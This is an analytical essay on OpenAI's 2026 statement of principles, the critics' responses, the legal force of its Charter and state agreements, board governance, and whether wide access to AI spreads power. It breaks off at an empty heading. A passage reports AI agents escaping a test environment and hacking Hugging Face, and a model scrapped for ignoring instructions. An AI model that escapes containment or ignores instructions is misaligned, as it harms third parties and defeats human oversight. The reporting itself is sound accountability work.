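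OpenAI supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most capable models to report publicly on catastrophic risks and that protect whistleblowers. It wanted Congress to go further and require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate these models. Under OpenAI's proposal, a comprehensive federal law would override state laws on the same risks once it was in place. OpenAI had also wanted a single national approach in November, but had not asked for compulsory federal tests. Altman said democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, and in this agenda those processes are mostly ordinary legislation, which OpenAI lobbies over along with others.

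*Built for broad benefit* followed on June 8. ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* calls it "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", apparently its original title. Altman and Pachocki divided OpenAI's history into a phase of research, a phase as a product company, and a "third phase" that was just beginning. They wrote that the economy was starting to reshape itself around AI, and that the central question was now how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy enough for everyone to benefit from it.

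They set three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while trying to see that the gains were widely shared, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and argued that researchers would need such help to make enough progress on alignment. They also renewed the idea of an international organization, which could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety or society's defences fell behind.

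Giving everyone a personal AGI takes the argument about access as far as it can go. Altman and Pachocki do not say who would pay for it or whether everyone's would be equally good. Differences in quality matter a great deal because power is relative. A person with a personal AGI would be far more capable than before but could still be much weaker than a company running millions of better ones.

In April Altman had named "a small handful of companies" as those who might hold too much power. In June he and Pachocki widened the list to "a few companies, governments, or individuals". The broader concern was not entirely new, since Altman had already warned in *The Gentle Singularity* against concentrating superintelligence with "any person, company, or country". But the wider list makes the argument harder to complete, because cheap access to AI might help customers against a company that overcharges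 them, but it is less obvious how it would help citizens against a government with an automated army.

### Which premises carry the weight

The argument depends most on the claim that access spreads power. Without it, cheap compute and freedom for users might still benefit people, but they would do nothing about concentrated power. People close to OpenAI have doubts about this claim. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on Boaz Barak's blog Windows on Theory, points out that AI systems keep getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centers. Barak is a computer scientist who reviewed a draft of *Three Observations*. The few who can afford such systems might capture all the economic value the systems create. The premise about compute has the same problem, because whoever builds the data centers also controls them.

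In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) worried about a world in which "a few people operating a large computer" could do what once took thousands of experts. He repeated OpenAI's three goals but called the work on an automated researcher and alignment "by far the most urgent", ahead of the personal AGI.

The choice between a few companies and people at large is also open to dispute. Dean Ball of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that AI could free them from that need. People might keep the vote but lose their influence. Yet in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) favored a balance in which no person or small group can dominate the rest, rather than as much decentralization as possible. Ball thought it just as wrong if any malicious individual could easily harm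 thousands or millions of people.

That makes the premise about society's defences more important than its place in Altman's list suggests. Wide access includes attackers, so it is safe only if the defences keep up. If they don't, OpenAI will have to give up some of the access its case depends on. Altman allowed for this in April, when he imagined trading some empowerment for more resilience. By November, OpenAI was giving human empowerment as a reason to limit superintelligence as well as to build it.

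## The critics' case

Technology journalists wrote most of the published criticism of Altman's post, soon after it appeared. Their articles for Euronews, heise, The Decoder, eWeek and TechRadar quote no outside experts. Jeff Jarvis, who writes about the history of print and edits a book series on AI, is one of the few scholars known to have responded. His blog post, *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists* (Jarvis, 2026), is short and scornful. Independent defenders are at least as hard to find, so the answers to the critics come mostly from OpenAI.

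### A commercial company's principles

The most common reading is that Altman put in writing a change that had already happened, from nonprofit laboratory to commercial company. Business Insider's article, as copied on index.vn, lists three differences from the Charter: less about AGI, nothing about stepping aside for a rival, and vaguer commitments. Digital Today reported this list to readers in South Korea, and Desmarais drew up a similar one. The bluntest version is in a Substack newsletter, *Their principles* (2026), which contrasts "the verbs of a fiduciary" in 2018 with "the verbs of a press release" in 2026. Its writer considers the change normal, because companies grow up and are embarrassed by promises they made when they were small and broke. The writer thinks hiding the change would be scandalous, and credits Altman for being open about it.

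heise adds that OpenAI now wants a political role as well as a commercial one, with a say in the rules for today's AI. Its writer suggests that the pledge against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT was already attacking OpenAI's ties to US politics.

Commercial pressure was strong that month. Business Insider had reported, according to index.vn, that investors trading existing shares valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion and OpenAI in the mid-$800 billions. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) wrote that OpenAI's current directors press it harder for returns than the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and saw little chance of a second dismissal. This is a columnist's judgement, which is hard to check from outside. If Olson is right, it matters because the nonprofit's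 board is the part of OpenAI that is supposed to put the mission ahead of money.

In TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct*, Graham Barlow argues that the more seriously OpenAI takes Altman's aim of wide access, the harder it will have to compete. Getting AI to everyone usually means shipping faster, building it into more products and reaching more users, and technology companies compete on those things. Barlow adds that safety requires restraint, which conflicts with the speed needed for scale. OpenAI's answer would be iterative deployment, but that works only if the company is willing to hold back a product when an earlier release has gone badly, and it has more to lose by holding back when a rival is close behind.

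OpenAI doesn't dispute that it became a commercial company, and Altman and Pachocki described the ChatGPT years as a distinct phase in its history. But OpenAI denies that commerce has displaced the mission. Altman's post is weak evidence that it has. The corporate changes of 2019 and 2025 are far better evidence of the commercial turn than his choice of verbs. "Codify" is also too strong a word for a blog post that changed no rule. The critics can fairly say that Altman wrote in 2026 as if money and mission would never conflict, although OpenAI's 2018 Charter stated whose interests came first if they did.

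### Reasons for decisions OpenAI had already made

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the post as a justification of OpenAI's business. Altman gives some support to this reading when he says that a belief in universal prosperity drives the things OpenAI does that "look weird", such as buying compute far beyond its revenue and building data centers all over the world. Keegan, in *Altman: We do "weird" things like building massive data centers*, suggests that Altman may also be defending advertising. On this view, Anthropic offers little for free and keeps its best tools for paying customers, while OpenAI can reach everyone only if advertisers pay. Free access for a billion people does need funding, but Altman never mentions advertising in the post, so this is a guess.

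The Decoder also suspects that Altman was answering critics of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, though he doesn't mention the deal either. According to Desmarais, Anthropic refused in February to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI signed its deal on February 28. Some users left ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude in protest.

OpenAI was arguing for "democratized access" in February 2023, long before it spent $34 billion in a single year, which contradicts the claim that Altman made up the principles to fit the spending. Critics can still make a weaker argument. A company interested only in growth might also have made every decision on Altman's list, so the list can't show which motive was at work. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI gave up revenue, or gave away something valuable, because a principle required it.

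The Decoder also questions the word "decentralized". If a billion people use OpenAI's models, the use of AI is spread widely, but one company still sets the prices and the rules and can withdraw the service. OpenAI could thus remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralization. In June, Keegan reported an example of the danger that a company may withdraw its service. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone.

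OpenAI partly replied in its November statement on superintelligence, writing that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". In April, The Decoder had found this possibility missing from the principles. But competition among the few companies that can afford the largest data centers would still leave power with "a small handful of companies", the outcome Altman warned against.

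Jarvis also objects to the word "democratization". He thinks it happens through government and the vote, and that companies can't supply it. Altman partly agrees, since he wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. The Decoder asked how this fits with AI labs putting millions into super PACs, US campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a more specific charge from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. In September he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits of AI companies. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents. It also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety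 law with independent audits and shutdown controls.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can want one audit law and oppose another. Lobbying is also an ordinary part of democracy and compatible with believing in democratic decisions. But "democratic processes" are a weak restraint on OpenAI if it can spend heavily to influence their outcomes.

### A standard to measure OpenAI by

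The most favorable outside reading is Harvey's (2026) eWeek article, *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. Harvey thinks the most useful thing about the post is that it exists, because regulators and users now have something concrete to judge later decisions against. The article then applies the principles to three recent events.

OpenAI does well on formal procedures. Two weeks before the post, it published an updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe risks. Harvey calls the updated framework serious work.

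OpenAI does worse on internal culture. Harvey cites a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 current and former employees. They reported that Sutskever had compiled 70 pages of Slack messages alleging that Altman misled the board about safety protocols. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping superintelligence under control. The team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work. When the reporters asked to speak to someone working on "existential safety", a spokesperson did not recognize the term.

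Harvey's last example is the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. All three events happened before the post, so they can't be evidence that OpenAI broke the principles in it, but they explain why Harvey ends by doubting that OpenAI is the right body to enforce its own standard.

Barlow takes nearly the opposite view from Harvey of the post as a standard. Barlow thinks principles should be clear and emphatic, and that these are soft enough to give OpenAI more freedom than it had before. Barlow is mostly right about the wording, since outsiders can check so few of Altman's promises. Harvey also overlooks the Charter, which already gave outsiders a standard that was stricter in several places.

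Altman writes that it is "very fair to critique us on every decision" and that OpenAI deserves enormous scrutiny. Barlow reads this as the language of a company already under scrutiny and ready to justify itself in public. That readiness has some value, but inviting criticism doesn't give critics any power to make OpenAI act on it.

The same complaint was made again in November, when Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that rises only after a developer has proved its safeguards is still a limit, though it would be meaningless if each developer judged its own proof.

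Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked that Altman was well placed to slow that progress himself. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, a commitment that outsiders can check much more easily than a call for limits.

### The safety duties missing from the post

Altman says little about who inside OpenAI can stop an unsafe release. He doesn't mention the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has that power and, according to OpenAI, oversees safety and security across the whole organization, including the business. He also leaves out the concern in the Charter that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for precautions.

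No prominent critic seems to have focused on this omission, but some have made closely related arguments. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune two months before the post that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety. He said this would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by a group of campaigners, grades OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California's attorney general. It doesn't discuss the April post. The campaigners count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, most recently the preparedness team. The agreement requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, and the campaigners doubt that it has. By their count, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano,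 an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director.

The campaigners' findings on conflicts of interest are the most relevant to what Altman left out. They report that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after its agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with one of them, the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. These are large conflicts of interest, and OpenAI had promised to keep such conflicts small, though the shareholdings don't prove that it paid too much or chose the wrong supplier.

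OpenAI can answer that a short statement of principles is not a list of its legal duties, and that those duties still apply even if Altman doesn't mention them. He also discusses safety, under resilience. OpenAI's answer is weaker on accountability. The company tells policymakers that these five principles guide its work, but someone who read only the principles would not know that a committee can halt a release.

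### What the coverage got wrong

Several articles report changes that didn't happen. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, including the stop-and-assist clause, and Willison cited it as a standing document the day after OpenAI posted the principles. Yet *Their principles* says of the clause, "It is gone. Not amended. Not re-scoped. Gone." *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) says the five principles replaced the founding charter.

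Desmarais makes a related mistake by describing the post as an update to an existing document called "Our Principles". The older document is the Charter, and Altman does not present his post as a new edition of it. Desmarais also writes that OpenAI might use ChatGPT against models that could create pathogens, but Altman calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen and never mentions ChatGPT.

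Journalists disagreed about whether the post was about AGI. Business Insider and Desmarais thought OpenAI had moved away from AGI. Keegan presented the post as principles for a company inching toward AGI, and wrote "AGI" in places where Altman had written "AI".

Jarvis quotes Altman as saying that "AI will dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity", and takes this as a boast about the machine. The subject of Altman's full sentence is "what people will be able to do with AI". The comparison with electricity may still be hubris, as Jarvis says, but the sentence is close to Jarvis's own lesson from history, that what matters in the end is what other people make with a technology.

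Business Insider and others read a great deal into Altman's remark about trading empowerment for resilience. *Their principles* interprets it as OpenAI announcing which principle it would abandon next. Jarvis translates it as "he'll hold onto power because he knows best". That is unkind, but it exposes a gap. Altman doesn't say who would decide how much freedom to give up for safety, which is surely one of the key decisions about AI.

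### Where the two sides disagree

With the misreadings set aside, OpenAI and its critics agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both think that concentrated power is a danger, that AI brings serious risks, and that OpenAI is now a commercial company with great influence. They differ on six questions:

1. **Does either document bind OpenAI?** Critics see a post that nobody outside the company can enforce, and an older Charter that its chief executive no longer mentions. OpenAI's agreements with two states do refer to the Charter.
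2. **Does wide access to AI spread power?** OpenAI's case depends on it. The Decoder's objection is that people can gain the use of AI while a few suppliers keep control of it.
3. **How much freedom should users have, and who should set the limits?** Altman promises users wide latitude, but in practice OpenAI writes most of the rules, and after Tumbler Ridge critics asked whom it answers to when it gets one wrong.
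4. **Will OpenAI's spending on compute make everyone better off?** Altman says that cheap and plentiful AI requires it. The same spending could mainly enrich the company's owners and suppliers, some of whom also run OpenAI.
5. **Can society build defences as fast as AI creates dangers?** If it can't, releasing ever more capable models widely is a poor safety strategy, however much OpenAI learns from each release.
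6. **Would OpenAI still stop competing to help a safer rival?** It has never withdrawn the promise. Critics doubt that a company preparing to sell shares to the public would keep it.

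## Whether either document binds OpenAI

Altman's 2026 principles, which OpenAI now presents to policymakers, have no legal force of their own. They are a blog post that Altman reserves the right to revise, and nobody outside OpenAI can enforce them. The Charter, which Altman doesn't mention in the post, also began as a page on the company's website, but it gained some legal force in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote it into the agreements that let OpenAI restructure.

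### What the two states secured

The attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable trusts and the assets they hold in the state. His Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI made 20 commitments in return.

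Under the fourth paragraph of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which the paragraph describes as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this creates only a duty to publish and that the rest is description. That argument is weaker against Delaware's summary, which lists "the PBC using the principles" among the commitments. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an attorney in Jennings's office also called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which suggests that the office cared whether OpenAI followed it.

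If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, it would plainly break the California memorandum. If it left the Charter up but ignored a clause, Bonta would have a harder case. He would first have to convince the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum, that OpenAI had promised to follow the Charter. He would then have to show that OpenAI had violated it, for example by "unduly" concentrating power. The memorandum sets no penalty, but OpenAI can't withdraw from it without the state's written consent, and Bonta made his approval depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. He can also raise the Charter in private, since senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet his office every quarter.

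OpenAI has more freedom to rewrite the Charter than to delete it. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights over the company, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list does not include changes to the Charter. The same paragraph mentions a "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the company, not the 2018 Charter.

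The memorandum also identifies the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. If it includes later versions, OpenAI could weaken a clause and still comply. Reading it as the October 2025 text fits better with a concession that Delaware valued, but a judge would have to decide.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring. The coalition welcomed the Charter's inclusion, but wrote that its promise to help a safer rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate contains the mission but not that promise. OpenAI Group is also not a party to the memorandum, which is between only the attorney general and the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore promises what OpenAI Group will do, and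 must use its control of the company to keep those promises.

| Commitment | Where it has legal force | What must happen before OpenAI changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's five principles | Nowhere | Nothing, though Altman promises an explanation |
| The Charter | The agreements with the two states | No notice to California |
| The mission | The certificates of incorporation | For the company's mission, the nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice to California |
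| The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions | The company's certificate | The nonprofit's written approval |
| The Safety and Security Committee's powers | A 2024 board resolution and a contract with the company | Advance notice to California of any material change |

Members of the public have no evident right to sue over any of this. They are not parties to the memorandum, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. Musk sued as a donor, and the court found that he had sued too late. Campaigners therefore have to lobby the people who can sue. In a May 2026 press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, urged Bonta to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI".

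### When only the mission counts

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for safety than for the rest of its business. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. If the company would lose billions of dollars by holding back a model for two months for safety reasons, the directors could not weigh that loss in their decision.

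This rule is the closest thing in OpenAI's legal structure to the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity, but it covers far less. Not For Private Gain criticized it for not extending to lobbying. It presumably wouldn't cover the choice of a chip supplier either, even one in which directors own shares. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the rule covers.

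The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is supposed to enforce the rule. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority.

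The best evidence that the committee uses these powers is Kolter's testimony of May 12 in Musk's lawsuit. The coalition's September assessment of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026), quotes him: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that at other times the committee's requests for more data had held up a release, and that nobody had pushed back.

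Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that someone at OpenAI can slow a release and has done so. It would be stronger evidence if he had named the models or said how long the delays lasted. A committee may meet no resistance because everyone respects it, or because it has not yet asked for a serious sacrifice.

A much harder test came in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the coalition, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

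The coalition thinks these decisions may have broken the mission-only rule. That is possible, but nobody has shown that concern for money influenced them. The decisions also show a weakness in the rule, which governs what directors may consider and so does little good when a decision never reaches them. Engineers decided whether to keep the test running, and it isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

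The committee would need staff to find out about such things in time. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about safety researchers, whom the Foundation doesn't need in order to supervise the company, but this is still a strange way to describe a body that can veto a release.

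### The people on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September gave the Foundation a second director of its own, as the memorandum called for. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. Whatever the motive, Christiano brings expertise in AI safety to the board.

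When the company needs the nonprofit Foundation's written approval, most of the directors considering the request also sit on the company's board. OpenAI requires them to take annual training on the different duties they owe to each body, which may help an honest director notice a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director in management. By the coalition's count, six of the ten Foundation directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six include Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

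Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of them in any 12 months. They might therefore remove a director who put the mission first at great cost to investors, although the Foundation could choose the replacement. The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry, because its warrant pays out only if the share price rises sharply before a deadline. The coalition worried that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

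All these powers depend on a special class of shares, Class N, that the Foundation holds. The Foundation's board may give up these shares after notifying California. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive the stock market listing planned for 2027.

### What California sued over

California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, not over the Charter. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance as the grounds. He could have brought both claims against a company that had never signed an agreement with him.

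He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments that it did not have. He wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and an order to change how it tests models could matter much more.

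OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court had not ruled by early December.

The suit does show how a company's public statements can have legal force without a contract. If a company says that monitors are running when they are not, it may have deceived its customers. Very little in Altman's post could be challenged this way, because he mostly wrote the principles as beliefs and hopes. The law thus gives companies a reason to write their principles that way.

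Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach of its own published framework for severe risks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither the Charter nor Altman's post is a framework of that kind, so OpenAI could not be fined under SB 53 for ignoring either one.

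### The right to revise

Under Altman's fifth principle, adaptability, OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions "as we learn more" and will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Tying updates to learning implies a limit on them, because OpenAI should be able to point to what it learned. A new principle adopted just before a big contract, with no new evidence behind it, would be hard to defend on Altman's own terms.

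The second part of the promise is weak because Altman sets no deadline for the explanation. OpenAI could change a principle in January and explain the change in June. He also doesn't offer to consult anyone or to say what evidence would be enough to justify a change. It is unclear which principles he means. OpenAI still introduces the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", while its policy agenda describes the company's work as "guided by five core principles". OpenAI therefore has two sets of operating principles, and neither text establishes which prevails. A fair reading would apply the promise to both.

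Altman illustrates adaptability with a future in which OpenAI has to trade some empowerment for more resilience. If a new model were very good at finding flaws in hospital software, OpenAI might restrict what most users could do with it until the hospitals had fixed the flaws. Altman is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will stay important, and gives no such assurance about empowerment. This suggests a rough order of priority, but he does not say how serious a danger would have to be to justify the trade.

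The agreements with the states fill part of that gap. Restricting users because a model is dangerous is surely a safety decision, so if it reaches the company's board, the directors would have to decide it on the mission alone. They could not keep the restrictions light to protect sales, or use danger as an excuse to reserve a valuable model for the customers who paid most. Altman doesn't mention this rule, although it would make his example considerably more reassuring.

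### How OpenAI has changed its commitments

Most of the known changes came before April 2026, so they could not have broken Altman's promise to explain. They are still the best evidence of how OpenAI behaves when a commitment becomes inconvenient.

The clearest case of a broken promise is the compute that OpenAI pledged to its superalignment team and reportedly did not deliver. The pledge named a figure, unlike almost anything in the Charter or the 2026 principles. But no agreement with a state existed at the time, and nobody outside the company could have enforced the pledge. OpenAI has also closed safety teams several times. That does not always break a promise, since a company can move the same work elsewhere, but such a move would hardly explain the missing compute.

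The mission in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024 no longer includes the word "safely", but this is less serious than the headlines suggest, because the Charter's mission sentence never included it. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, points out that the wording in the tax return does have legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its purpose.

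The campaigners say OpenAI dropped the word quietly, but Fortune reports that the company addressed the wording changes when it announced its restructuring. The tax form is now a poor guide to the binding text, because the attorneys general protected the mission as stated in the certificates of incorporation. The coalition found no public change to that mission in the ten months after the restructuring.

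A bigger change, which got less attention, was to the nonprofit's control over AGI. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Since October 2025 the Foundation has had no such right, beyond its veto on safety and its power over the company's board. The coalition called this "a poignant loss" but conceded that the old arrangement would have been difficult to combine with a stock market listing. That is a commercial reason for the change, rather than a finding by OpenAI that nonprofits were bad at governing AGI.

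Since April, OpenAI has changed the principles only by shortening them on its policy page, without explaining the change there. This is at most a trivial breach, since a summary has to leave something out. Altman and Pachocki went further in June, when they set out three new goals for the company without mentioning the five principles or the Charter. But goals are different from principles, and these are compatible with the April post. OpenAI has not yet made a change large enough to test Altman's promise.

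### The annual report

OpenAI's agreements with the states also require OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, which would make the first report due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when the coalition published its assessment in early September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum doesn't specify a due date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year.

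The coalition asked for eight things in the report, including an account of when the safety committee had used its powers and how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to help a safer rival. OpenAI does not have to cover any of them. It could satisfy the wording with a list of charitable grants and customers served, without mentioning the Charter.

Until a report appears, outsiders must rely largely on what critics can piece together. In September the coalition found OpenAI compliant with five of its 20 commitments and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no evidence to the contrary. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It counted the Charter clause among the five because the document was still on the website, which is a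 low bar but the only part of the clause that outsiders can check.

### Rules that can change

Altman is right that fixed rules become outdated. The Charter, for example, does not mention users. The coalition complains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is out of date. People who want OpenAI to keep its promises also want it to update its rules, and the two demands are consistent.

A company most wants to change a rule when the rule is about to restrict it. OpenAI did not keep its promise to set aside a fifth of the compute for the superalignment team when compute was scarce, which is the only time such a promise is useful. The nonprofit's right to govern AGI disappeared before anyone had to use it. Both commitments gave way to the pressure they were meant to resist. GPT-2 is a better example of OpenAI learning, but there it was relaxing its caution about a product, which is easier than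 accepting a restriction.

OpenAI can change its company's mission only with the Foundation's approval and after giving California three weeks' notice. It could treat the Charter and the five principles similarly, by publishing a proposed change with its reasons and waiting before adopting it. It could also ask for the consent of Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI could still revise the documents as it learned, but it would be harder to abandon a promise as soon as it became difficult to keep.

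Procedures may still fail if everyone who runs them has the same financial interest. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve conflicts between money and mission "in favor of financial interest". Kolter's two delays are slight evidence against such a broad conclusion. OpenAI could strengthen this evidence by publishing which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what the company lost by waiting.

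## Whether wide access spreads power

Under the principle of democratization, Altman promises that OpenAI will give everyone access to AI and will work to ensure that democratic processes settle the key decisions about AI, in line with "egalitarian principles" that he doesn't spell out. OpenAI can keep the promise of access on its own, by improving its products and charging less for them. The promise about decisions is harder for any company to keep, because it would have to accept some decisions that it would not have made.

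### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

AI companies use the word "democratization" for at least four different aims, according to Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*:

- **Use:** more people can afford AI tools and find them easy to work with.
- **Development:** more people can build AI systems or alter existing ones. The authors' example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built in a year and that works in 46 languages.
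- **Profits:** more people share in the money. Governments could tax AI companies, or a company could sign a "windfall clause", which would oblige it to give away part of its profits if they ever reached something like 1% of the world's economic output.
- **Governance:** the people whom AI affects have a say in who uses it, who builds it and who profits.

These aims can conflict. Few people outside pharmaceutical research need an AI tool for discovering drugs, and someone could use the same tool to find new poisons. If voters decided that only licensed researchers should have it, governance of the tool would become more democratic, but its use would become less democratic. Everyone could still benefit from the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, since wide access is democratic only if the people it affects want it. Otherwise, they would rather call it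 "broad accessibility". They are right about the word "democratic", but a cheap tool can help someone even if nobody voted on it.

Altman promises people access to use AI, and his promise about decisions concerns how it is governed. Under the principle of universal prosperity, he leaves the handling of profits to governments. He doesn't mention helping outsiders build or alter AI models. The claim that access spreads power therefore depends on what people gain by using a system that somebody else owns.

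### A provider with a billion users

If one company runs an AI model on its own computers and a billion people use it, the company holds nearly all of the five powers that matter. The table compares this case with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Who can ... | Model on the company's computers | Model that a user has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules? | The company | The user, who can also retrain the model |
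| Cut someone off? | The company | Not the developer |
| Read the logs? | The company | Whoever runs the computer |
| Buy more compute? | The company, on a vast scale | The user, within a budget |
| Use the strongest unreleased model? | The company and anyone it lets in | The developer and anyone it lets in |

OpenAI is such a provider. It banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which it could do only because it can examine what people type. In September 2026 it scrapped a finished upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe* (2026). That was probably sensible, but its customers had no part in the decision. But OpenAI doesn't always decide alone. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that the Trump administration reviewed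 GPT-5.6 before its release in July, making it the first leading American model to go through such a process.

If OpenAI kept a tenth of its compute and divided the rest equally among a billion users, it would have about 110 million times as much as any one of them. If compute then became ten times cheaper, OpenAI and each user could have ten times as much, but the ratio would stay the same.

Users do have one important power, which is to leave. Losing one user makes almost no difference to OpenAI, but the company could not survive losing most of its customers. How much power this gives users depends on whether they have alternatives.

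### The case that access shifts power

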